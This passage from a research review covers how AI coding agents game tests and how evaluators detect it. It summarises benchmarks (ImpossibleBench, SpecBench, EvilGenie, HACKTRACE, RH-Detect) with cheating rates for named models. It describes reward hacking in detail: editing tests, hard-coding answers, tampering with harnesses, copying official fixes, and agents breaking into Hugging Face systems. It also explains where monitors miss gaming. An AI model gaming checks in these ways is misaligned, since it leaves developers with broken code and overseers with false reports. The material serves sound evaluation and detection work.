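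VERINA, CLEVER and Verus-SpecGym use small, self-contained problems. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) is closer to ordinary development because its 420 postcondition tasks, in Python and Java, come from 121 real projects. Specifications for a whole system also have to describe stored data, other services and events over time, so good results on single functions may not carry over to whole systems.

### Checking prose against code

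Most projects have no formal specification, only documents in ordinary language. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) presents a way to check these documents against existing code. It focuses mainly on the replacement of old business systems. A company rebuilding such a system often writes the requirements by studying the old code, and any mistake in them can end up in both the new software and its tests.

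A fidelity probe is a question about the program's behaviour, together with an answer taken from the code. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the code and writes a question and its answer. For example, it might ask which discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, with the answer 15%.
2. A second model call answers the question from the document alone, without seeing the code or the first answer.
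3. A third call compares the two answers.
4. If they match, the probe counts as agreement. If the document gives a conflicting answer, such as 20%, it counts as a contradiction. If the document doesn't provide an answer, it counts as a gap.

The fidelity score is the number of agreements divided by the number of probes. A model then uses the contradictions and gaps to revise the document. Erata and colleagues kept a separate set of questions for scoring, which this model never saw.

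The method was tested on CardDemo, a public credit-card application with 15 COBOL programs. After seven revisions, the document's fidelity on 911 held-out probes rose from 0.587 to 0.885. Contradictions fell from 120 to 46, and gaps fell from 256 to 59. When a model revised the document by rereading the code, without probes, fidelity reached 0.817. The first revision brought most of the gain, and in the last one, 21 probes improved and 21 got worse. The official documentation for Redis, a database, scored only 0.58, but 242 of its 255 failures were gaps, and user documentation doesn't have to describe everything the code does.

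Human checks of the method's accuracy had mixed results. An expert judged 119 of 120 reference answers correct, but only 93 of 120 verdicts on the original documents. Five of 30 edits had introduced false claims. Another test used a private system whose requirements professional analysts had already audited. Failing probes pointed to 33 of the 43 requirements that the analysts had flagged and to 374 of the 829 they hadn't. The audit wasn't exhaustive, so not all of those 374 are necessarily false alarms, but a team would still have a lot of findings to read.

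The comparison step may also miss exact limits, such as the boundary of the shop's discount. It can treat a general statement that the program checks a limit as if it matched the limit itself.

Relying on the probes also assumes that the code is correct. If the old program had used `>` by mistake, revising the requirements to match its probes would add the mistake to them. When reviewing new changes, a team could use contradictions to find where the code and the document differ, but someone who knows the intended behavior would have to decide which to fix.

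### Planting faults to test the verifier

All these methods check the specification. An evaluator also needs to know what the verifier does when it receives a bad one. A good reviewer would question the issue before approving code that follows it, and planted faults can measure how often that happens:

1. Collect specifications that people have checked, each with some changes known to be correct or wrong.
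2. Make a copy of each specification and plant one fault in it. Record an input on which the original and the copy require different results.
3. Leave evidence of the true requirement where the verifier can find it, for example in a contract, an example or the existing code. Otherwise nobody could detect the fault.
4. Give the verifier the original and the copy in separate sessions, in random order. Let it answer "query the specification" as well as "accept" or "reject".
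5. Compare each answer with the record of what was planted.

For the discount, both versions of the project would include the contracts, which promise the discount from 100 units:

| Issue | Condition in the code | Good answer | Error to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "100 units or more" (original) | `>=` | Accept | Wrongly querying the issue |
| "100 units or more" (original) | `>` | Reject | Wrongly querying the issue |
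| "over 100 units" (planted fault) | `>` | Query the issue | Silently accepting the code |
| "over 100 units" (planted fault) | `>=` | Query the issue | Silently rejecting the code |

This gives three rates:

- report rate = planted faults that the verifier identifies ÷ all planted faults
- silent-following rate = planted faults that determine the verdict without a query ÷ all planted faults
- false query rate = sound specifications that the verifier questions ÷ all sound specifications

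The first two percentages needn't add up to 100%, because a verifier might read the contracts, judge the code by the right rule and never mention the mistake in the issue. This outcome should be counted separately: the verdict is correct, but the next agent to read the issue may repeat the error. A query about something other than the planted fault shouldn't count as a report.

The planted faults should cover all four kinds. An evaluator can add a test for a particular function name, delete a requirement from the issue but keep its test, remove a boundary test, or change a number in the statement. For formal specifications, CLEVER's list of real mistakes is a good source. The evaluator also needs the matched originals to detect a verifier that questions every specification, since it would report every planted fault. If a verifier reports 80 of 100 planted faults, its true report rate could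 plausibly lie between 71% and 87%, so comparing two similar verifiers takes several hundred pairs.

The closest data come from the CLEVER audit, although its faults were accidental. The final list combined Claude's findings with a check by CLEVER's creators, and contained 81 faulty entries (the 80 specifications and one helper function) and 80 sound ones. Over all their runs, GPT-5.4 flagged 76 faulty entries and eight sound ones, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 flagged 62 faulty entries and one sound one. Five of the eight sound entries that GPT-5.4 flagged involved problems with more than one reasonable reading, where the author might have welcomed a question.

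Half of CLEVER's entries were faulty, which is probably far more than in a well-run project. If only 50 of 1,000 specifications were faulty and each model's rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would find about 47 of them and raise 95 false queries, so a third of its queries would be justified. Kimi would find about 38 and raise 12 false queries, so three-quarters of its queries would be justified. A team with little time for queries might prefer Kimi, even though it misses more faults.

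Sosso and colleagues also recorded what happened when the models had to write code for the official specifications and prove it correct:

| Model | Reported the specification as faulty | Proved code correct against it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 of 81 | 34 of 81 | 3 of 81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 of 81 | 33 of 81 | 7 of 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39 of 81 | 24 of 81 | 18 of 81 |

The models raised no false queries here, but they produced valid proofs for between 30% and 42% of the faulty entries without reporting a problem. The code in those proofs may still be right, since a correct program can satisfy a specification that is too weak. The instructions probably also contributed, because they asked the models to report a fault if it made the task impossible, and a weak specification makes the task easier. An evaluator should run the planted-fault test with the exact instructions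 the verifier will have in practice, and those instructions should ask it to question a specification that permits too much.

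## When the author games the tests

An agent writing a change, like a reviewer, can find that a test conflicts with the specification. It can report the conflict, follow the specification and fail the test, or game the test by making it pass anyway. Agents also game sound tests, because making a test pass is sometimes easier than writing the code it is meant to check. METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025) describes models that modified tests or scoring code, or obtained the answers used to check their work.

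### Forms of test gaming

Suppose the shop's tests now include an order of 100 units at a price of 1, with an expected total of 90, and an agent's patch still uses `>`. Instead of repairing the condition, the agent could get a pass in several ways:

- It could change the test or its expected result, for example from 90 to 100.
- It could special-case the known input by adding a line that returns 90 for exactly this order. An order of 100 units at a price of 2 would still cost 200 instead of 180.
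- It could interfere with how the results are reported, so that a failure counts as a pass or the test never runs.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a grader is unreliable if it trusts output produced where the author of the change has control.

*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), divides these behaviours more finely. The team used an automated review to look for seven of them in the work of Qwen-Turbo, an Alibaba model, on tasks taken from real pull requests. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs.

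| Behaviour | What the agent does | Share of runs | Pass rate in these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes tests, expected outputs or skip marks | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Visible-test overfitting | Writes code that fits only the tests it can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes the settings that control how tests run | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses edits by reasoning about the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
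| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains or copies a ready-made fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Copying the official fix is cheating on a benchmark, which is meant to measure whether a model can write one. But the copied patch may well be correct, and a gate that only judges the code could reasonably accept it.

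Runs with tampering passed less often than average, but this doesn't prove that tampering is useless. An agent may tamper only after honest attempts fail, in which case these runs would include more of the hard tasks.

Gaming can also reverse a comparison between models. The Qwen Team trained one version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that penalised suspicious ways of getting information, and another without it. Across three SWE-bench benchmarks, the unmonitored version passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks and the monitored version on 61.1%. But the monitor flagged passes worth 28.6 percentage points for the unmonitored version and only 0.6 for the monitored one. Without those passes, the scores are 40.2% and 60.5%, so the model that scored lower on the tests was probably much better. However, the same monitor was used in training and to flag these passes, so if the monitored version learned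 to game the tests in ways the monitor misses, its adjusted score would still include those passes.

### Tasks that no honest author should pass

To count gamed patches, someone usually has to read them and decide which ones meet the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering a test so that it contradicts the specification. Code that meets the specification then fails the test, so any patch that passes should violate the specification.

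They make two kinds of alteration. If an order should cost 90, a "one-off" alteration changes the expected total to 91. A "conflicting" alteration keeps the test for 90 and adds another that expects 91 for the same order. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a task from an existing benchmark. Zhong and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each of which needs a single function.
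2. Have a language model, here Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests.
3. Run the altered tests on the official fix and on an empty patch that changes nothing. Discard the task if either one passes.
4. Give the agent the task, with full access to the tests. Tell it not to modify them, and to stop and explain if one contradicts the specification.
5. Let the agent submit up to 10 times, and tell it which tests failed.
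6. Count every pass as cheating. The cheating rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tasks.

The check in step 3 removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. The final set has 349 SWE-bench tasks of each kind. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to run, so its tasks went unchecked.

The check shows that the official fix fails an altered test, but not that the test contradicts the issue. OpenAI's audits found that tests often check details that the issue leaves out. If an issue doesn't specify the wording of an error message, a test that requires different wording from the official fix doesn't contradict the issue, and an agent that complies with the test has done nothing wrong.

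Conflicting tests should avoid this problem, but it may still be possible to pass some of them. In one of the paper's examples, from the astronomy library Astropy, the tests require an error message to match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that tried to use it. The testing tool accepts a match anywhere in the message, so a message that mentioned both names would pass. It's debatable whether such a message would violate the issue. A pass is therefore strong evidence of a violation, but not quite proof.

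### How often agents cheated

In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Models were also more likely to cheat when the original version of a task was easy, so they didn't cheat only on problems that were too hard for them.

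Models also differed in how they gamed the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing runs. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, changed what counted as "equal", or wrote code that gave different answers to the same call.

These rates are for models now more than a year old. Some figures for 2026 come from a separate test in which Anthropic gives its own models impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking* summarises the results from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How reports those for Claude Opus 4.7.

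| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts per cell. If so, 45% and 37.5% differ by only three attempts. The clearest change is that the newer models responded more to the instruction, while their default behaviour hardly improved.

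The evidence for later models is less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training environments at or near the lowest rates of any recent model. These rates can't be compared with those in the table because they measure something different. The card also describes how such behaviour can arise. Some training environments for computer use accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and related gaming then appeared in environments outside the training set.

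### Limiting access to the tests

Zhong and colleagues also changed the instructions and the agent's options to see what would reduce cheating. All the results below are for conflicting tasks:

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording instead of loose | Contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | Contest problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
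| Strict wording instead of loose | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording instead of loose | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Under the loosest prompt, the agent had to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems when their only instruction was to write code that followed the specification. The strict prompt, used for the main results, included an instruction to stop if a test was flawed, but it worked much less well on real projects than on contest problems. Giving the models the option to stop and ask for a person greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

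Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but lowered scores on the original tasks. Agents scored better on those tasks when they could read the tests but not edit them. In that version, Zhong and colleagues also restored the original tests before scoring. This setup was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests, but it can't stop an agent from special-casing the inputs it has read.

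Neither limit stops an agent from looking up the official fix. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about a project's future code by searching its history. An evaluator also has to remove later commits and restrict network access, as the Qwen Team did.

In ordinary development, a project can't lock its tests, because many good changes have to alter them. If the shop raises its discount threshold to 200 units, the test for 100 units must change too. A gate can run the old tests alongside the new ones and escalate any change that makes an old test fail, removes one or alters its expected result. A person can then compare the edited test with the specification.

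Special-casing can still get past these limits, so a reviewer has to look at the code or how the agent produced it. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as reviewers, which caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case the models missed, an agent followed an altered test that preferred outdated setting names and justified this as "backward compatibility".

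### Visible tests and held-out tests

ImpossibleBench relies on faulty tests, but an agent can also do badly when correct tests cover only part of the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

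Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, an average of 59 tests that each check a single feature. The second set, an average of 93 held-out tests, combines those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. Zhao and colleagues say that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. They define:

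gap = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the held-out tests

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out results was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies Zhao and colleagues used for repeated attempts.

The gap was also larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length is only a rough guide, because it explains about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

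### Does the gap measure gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call this the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as gaming. One run on the C compiler task was clearly gaming. Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table, and its "compiler" looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the automated search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

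Such deliberate exploits were rare, however. In a more typical case, a database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its features couldn't share information with each other. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate.

An honest agent can produce a large gap simply because it lacks skill. Suppose its features all work separately, but each has a 10% chance of failing when a test combines it with others. A held-out test that combines five features then passes 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), which gives a gap of 41 points. With ten features, the gap is 65 points. If larger programs have more features to combine, this alone could make the gap grow with program size.

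Several other results fit this explanation:

- Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas in ImpossibleBench they generally cheated more. If both benchmarks measured a tendency to game tests, the trends should agree.
- Making some combination tests visible reduced the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. On several other tasks it made little difference, probably because the agents couldn't make the features work together even when they knew that they had to.
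- A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests, still had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of it came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check for such errors, so a compiler that handled every valid program but never looked for errors could have a gap of about 20 points.

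An earlier study of GPU code by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, provides some evidence for the other side. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use rose from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Choosing whatever scores best on the visible measure explains why more attempts would widen the gap, while incapacity alone doesn't.

A third set of tests would help separate the two explanations. These tests would check single features, like the visible ones, but with new inputs that the agent never sees:

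| Program | Visible tests of single features | New tests of single features | Held-out tests of combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises the visible tests | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Has features that only work separately | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Meets the specification | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The drop from the visible tests to the new ones would measure how closely the program fits the tests the agent saw, and the further drop to the combination tests would measure how badly the features work together. Even the first drop wouldn't prove gaming, since an agent can write `>` instead of `>=` by mistake and fail a new test on an order of 100 units. An evaluator would also need direct evidence, such as code that refers to the test inputs.

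Another useful experiment would have the same model build the program from the specification alone, with no visible tests. If its held-out score rose, the visible tests had been drawing effort away from the real task. If the score stayed the same or fell, the model probably couldn't have done better.

Both kinds of program are wrong changes that pass the visible tests, and a gate can catch both with held-out tests. But limiting access to the tests doesn't help an agent that can't make its features work together.

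### Giving agents a way to report a bad test

Tests also contain faults that nobody planted, and an agent that notices one could report it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, examined whether agents would do so if given a tool for it. Agents without that option can cause serious harm. Gomez describes an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents faced tasks that were impossible as configured, looked for workarounds, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the contributing problems.

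The experiment used nine contest problems with real defects, where either the checker rejected valid solutions or the test data were wrong. Gomez varied whether the agent had a tool for reporting concerns about the tests to an independent authority, and whether a written policy prohibited editing the tests and hard-coding answers. Eight models tried each problem five times under each condition, for 360 runs per condition.

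| Condition | Runs with gaming | Runs with a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | No tool |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

When the prompt included a single sentence telling agents not to game the tests, but agents had neither the tool nor the policy, the gaming rate was 16.9%. With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models, both Gemini, still gamed the tests. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 50.6% with neither to 52.5% with both. The gaming rates are probably higher than for models in general, because Gomez left out six models that had gamed the tests in less than 8% of the initial runs.

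Even under the best condition, agents reported a defect in only about a quarter of runs. Some may not have noticed it, since a few of the defects were only in hidden tests. But many noticed the defect and didn't report it. Of the 720 runs where the reporting tool was available, 275 had visible reasoning or code comments that correctly identified the defect, and only about 80 of those also led to an accurate report. Agents filed another 73 accurate reports in runs where the reasoning and comments hadn't correctly identified the defect. A team that has such a tool should therefore keep monitoring the agents' reasoning, and shouldn't take the absence of a report as a sign that the tests are sound.

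Gomez's definition of gaming also includes some harmless cases. It counts any edit to a test file, even if the submitted solution was correct, as it was in 70 of the 193 runs with gaming in the table. Some of those agents may just have repaired a broken test. They should have disclosed the edit, but a correct solution doesn't violate the specification.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool itself, because its instructions told agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Testing the tool with a neutral description would show how many agents report without that encouragement.

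Of the 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. The experiment couldn't measure how often agents raise false alarms, though, because every problem on which they had the reporting tool was defective. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound tests, but without the tool. Before relying on these reports, a team should offer the tool on tasks whose tests people have checked, and count how often agents blame a sound test for their own failure.

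## Whether a verifier can recognise test gaming

In Gomez's experiment, agents that had noticed a defective test usually didn't report it, so a verifier often has to spot gaming without help from the agent that wrote the change. Spotting gaming is a separate task from judging whether the change is correct, because a wrong patch may be an honest mistake and an agent that tampers with a test may still submit correct code. An honest change flagged as gamed is therefore a false alarm, even if the gate should reject it for other reasons.

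### Three detectors on the same submissions

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detectors. Its benchmark, revised in May 2026, uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the collection of contest problems that ImpossibleBench also drew on. Agents can solve all but nine of them honestly. In those nine, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement.

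Each agent works for up to 10 minutes in a folder that holds the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. It can edit all of these. Gabor and colleagues hold back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of 10, and then apply the detectors:

- Held-out tests flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails at least one held-out test.
- Edit detection flags any change to the test cases or the script, including deletion.
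- An AI judge reads the problem and the final solution file. It labels the solution as gaming, as a legitimate attempt, or as a heuristic, meaning a shortcut that works for many inputs but not all.

Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, running 2025 models, each tried every problem. A person then reviewed the 27 submissions that any detector had flagged as possible gaming or that had passed every test even though the judge had called them heuristics. The published breakdown shows 14 gamed submissions, nine of them on the nine problems with faulty tests.

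| Detector | Gamed submissions caught | Other submissions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest failures, 3 heuristics |
| Edit detection | 1 of 14 | 5 or 6 deletions of the test script (the paper gives both figures) |
| AI judge (GPT-5), Codex and Claude Code only | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |

The held-out tests missed seven gamed submissions, four that passed every test and three that failed even the visible ones. They also wrongly flagged four honest submissions, three because their algorithms were slow and one because it overlooked an unusual input. Edit detection had little to find, because most of the gaming consisted of hard-coded answers. Gemini deleted the test script several times, but only after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.

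On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 detected every case of gaming and raised one false alarm. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no errors. GPT-5's other errors were on the problems with faulty tests, where Gabor and colleagues consider most of its answers defensible. They conclude that the judge is highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little to it.

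That conclusion rests on 12 gamed submissions, so the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The person also checked only a few of the unflagged submissions, so the count probably omits any gaming that every detector missed. Contest solutions are also short, and ImpossibleBench's AI reviewers did much worse on real projects.

### What the judge is given

The EvilGenie judge also couldn't have seen an edited test, because it read only the problem and the solution file. In one run, Gemini removed the time limit from the test script and then submitted a correct program, which contained no sign of the edit. The judge's results in the table exclude Gemini, and neither of the other two agents touched the test files, so the results don't show how well a judge recognises this kind of gaming. Gomez's judge couldn't see test edits either, which is why that experiment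 used a separate check for edited files.

An evaluator can give a judge three amounts of evidence:

- The final code can reveal an answer written in for a known input.
- The whole change also shows edits to tests and to the settings that control them.
- The log of actions also shows what the agent read and ran, such as a search for the official fix.

The judge always needs the specification, and it may also need the original tests. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with a wrong test case. Without seeing that test, the judge could easily have mistaken code written to pass it for an honest error.

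Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *HACKTRACE* how much a detector's success can depend on one kind of evidence. They collected 173,561 attempts at contest problems by a small model, Qwen3-8B, which they had told to pass the tests by any means necessary. The model could edit the tests in some attempts but not in others. They measured detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen gamed attempt a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest attempt at the same problem, with guessing scoring 0.5.

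A simple detector that used 15 features of the files' structure scored 0.988 where the tests were editable and 0.500 where they were read-only. It had learned to recognise edited tests, which were present in 98.2% of the gamed attempts where the tests were editable, and it was useless without them. Adding seven features that compared values in the code with the visible tests' inputs and outputs raised the read-only score to 0.973. An AI judge that had seen the structural features supplied most of the labels, which may have inflated the detectors' scores, although a person who audited 305 of the labels agreed with 97% of them.

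A verifier sometimes needs the log of an agent's actions to recognise test gaming. For one of the machine-learning tasks in *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed that 41 runs were gamed, and in all 41 the evidence came from the agent's actions and wasn't directly visible in its code.

### Telling gaming from honest failure

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of gaming. The checker may also be at fault. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in the wrong file. It wrongly passed because the checker was too weak to detect the mistake, and nothing suggested that the agent had exploited this weakness.

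*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, November 2026) measures whether AI monitors can distinguish gaming from honest failure. The monitored agent does office work rather than programming. It has to match four orders with their delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without a supporting delivery record. But an honest agent that records a wrong quantity and marks the order complete also gets too high a score.

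The labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program replays the agent's actions and checks for either kind of manipulation. It then undoes the manipulation in the final state to see whether the score falls. The monitors judge each run with one of three sets of evidence:

- A: the task and the agent's final report.
- B: the same, plus the full log of actions and results.
- C: the same as B, plus a list of what each action changed, such as an order leaving the list.

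The three monitors were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all far from today's strongest. They judged 60 runs by the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fourteen contained an attempt at gaming, 35 were honest failures, nine were honest successes, and Kezendirane excluded the other two. One prompt listed the two kinds of manipulation and told the monitor to count nothing else. The other defined manipulation by its effect on the score. These are the results with evidence C:

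| Monitor and prompt | Gaming caught | False alarms: all honest failures | False alarms: honest failures with inflated scores | False alarms: honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, list | 2 of 14 | 4 of 35 | 2 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Llama 8B, list | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 15 of 29 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 8B, effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini, list | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
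| Gemini, effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 9 |

Depending on the prompt, Llama 8B either flagged too much or missed too much. Gemini was better at separating gaming from honest failures with inflated scores, with an AUC of 0.80, although the plausible range is wide (0.66 to 0.93). The fixed rules did best, as expected, because they check for exactly the two kinds of gaming that the labels record.

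More evidence didn't always help. With the list prompt, Llama 8B caught three more cases of gaming when given C instead of B, but its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20. With the effect prompt, Gemini caught 11 cases when given B and 9 when given C. An evaluator should therefore test a judge with the same evidence it will have in use.

A single false alarm rate for all honest runs would depend on how many of them failed. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 50 gamed ones, 400 honest failures and 550 honest successes. At the measured rates, Llama 8B with the list prompt would catch 46 gamed runs and raise about 473 false alarms, more than half of them on honest successes. Gemini with the effect prompt would catch 32 and raise about 11. But Gemini's measured rate of zero false alarms on honest successes comes from only nine runs. Its true rate on such runs could be as high as 30%, which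 would add 165 false alarms to its total.

In a second experiment with far more honest runs, the monitor (Llama 8B with the list prompt and evidence C) flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. Nearly all of those failures had scores below the agent's real progress, so inflated scores can't explain the false alarms.

Kezendirane also tested a kind of gaming that neither the prompts nor the rules named. Gemini flagged none of the 25 cases, although most of its explanations mentioned the relevant action. With evidence B, Llama 8B flagged all 25 cases and none of 25 similar honest failures, but all its explanations described something that hadn't happened. An evaluator should score the explanation separately from the verdict, because a developer who investigates an alarm will start from the explanation.

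The evaluator also has to decide whether an unsuccessful attempt counts as gaming. Kezendirane counts it, while *Countdown-Code* considers only solutions that pass the visible tests. The choice matters most when the labels are used to train a detector. On problems with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and 0.998 at recognising attempts, while those trained only on successful gaming scored between 0.13 and 0.65. Successful cases show which changes could get through a merge gate, and failed attempts show which agents need closer supervision.

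### The same detector on different data

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, put eleven public datasets into a common format, with 92,761 entries in all. Some are multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, and others are logs of agents at work. Their October experiments with AI detectors used six of the datasets, which supplied 5,021 cases:

- School of Reward Hacks (2,046 cases) has short writing and coding tasks with a flawed scoring method.
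- A collection published under the name Jozdien (1,605) has coding and literary questions.
- TRACE (517) has long coding sessions in which an agent uses tools.
- MALT (419), from METR, has agents' work on software and research tasks.
- Countdown-Code (334) has arithmetic puzzles with a checker that the agent can rewrite.
- The Matonski prompts (100) have computing tasks with the expected answers in a readable file.

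About half the cases involve test gaming. The detectors are mostly cheap models, and each received the text of a case without its source or label.

| Detector | AUC, all cases | False alarm rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
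| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

A sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, also reached 0.960, but its provider withdrew it before the MALT test.

The combined score is a poor guide to how well detectors would review software changes, because the four easier datasets make up more than 80% of the cases. MALT and TRACE are closest to an agent's real work. On these two datasets, the four stronger detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate, and the share of gaming they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Session length may explain these drops, but the two datasets also differ from the others in their tasks and in who labelled them. The experiments left out the longest sessions, including more than a quarter of MALT's.

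False alarms make up a larger share of any verifier's flags when gaming is rare. If 20 of every 1,000 changes were gamed, Gemini would catch about 18 and raise about 22 false alarms.

Removing the agent's written reasoning from the text also changed the results. It raised the AUC of the small Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849 but, on a smaller set of cases, lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950. Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. It improved on every held-out dataset except School of Reward Hacks, where its AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. This is another reason for a team to test on its own projects.

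*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding sessions in which test gaming proved difficult to recognise. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions and software engineers checked them. The 249 honest sessions were hard to recognise as honest by design, because Claude had instructions to make them so. GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it compared several at once. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for the gamed and honest sessions. A coin toss would get about 50%, so the lower score suggests that the model leaned heavily towards one answer. That score is more relevant to a merge gate, which usually judges one change at a time.

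### When a change should edit a test

Any evaluation of a detector needs honest changes that look suspicious, such as honest edits to a test. If every gamed change in the sample edits a test and no honest change does, a detector that flags every edited test will get a perfect score. In use, it will also flag every developer who updates a test because the requirements have changed.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) found that agents changed tests in 49.6% of the pull requests that modified code under test. Many of these changes only add tests, so a detector could ignore additions and flag only edits and deletions. But that would flag people more often than agents, since an earlier study cited in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that people more often modify or delete existing tests, while agents more often add new ones.

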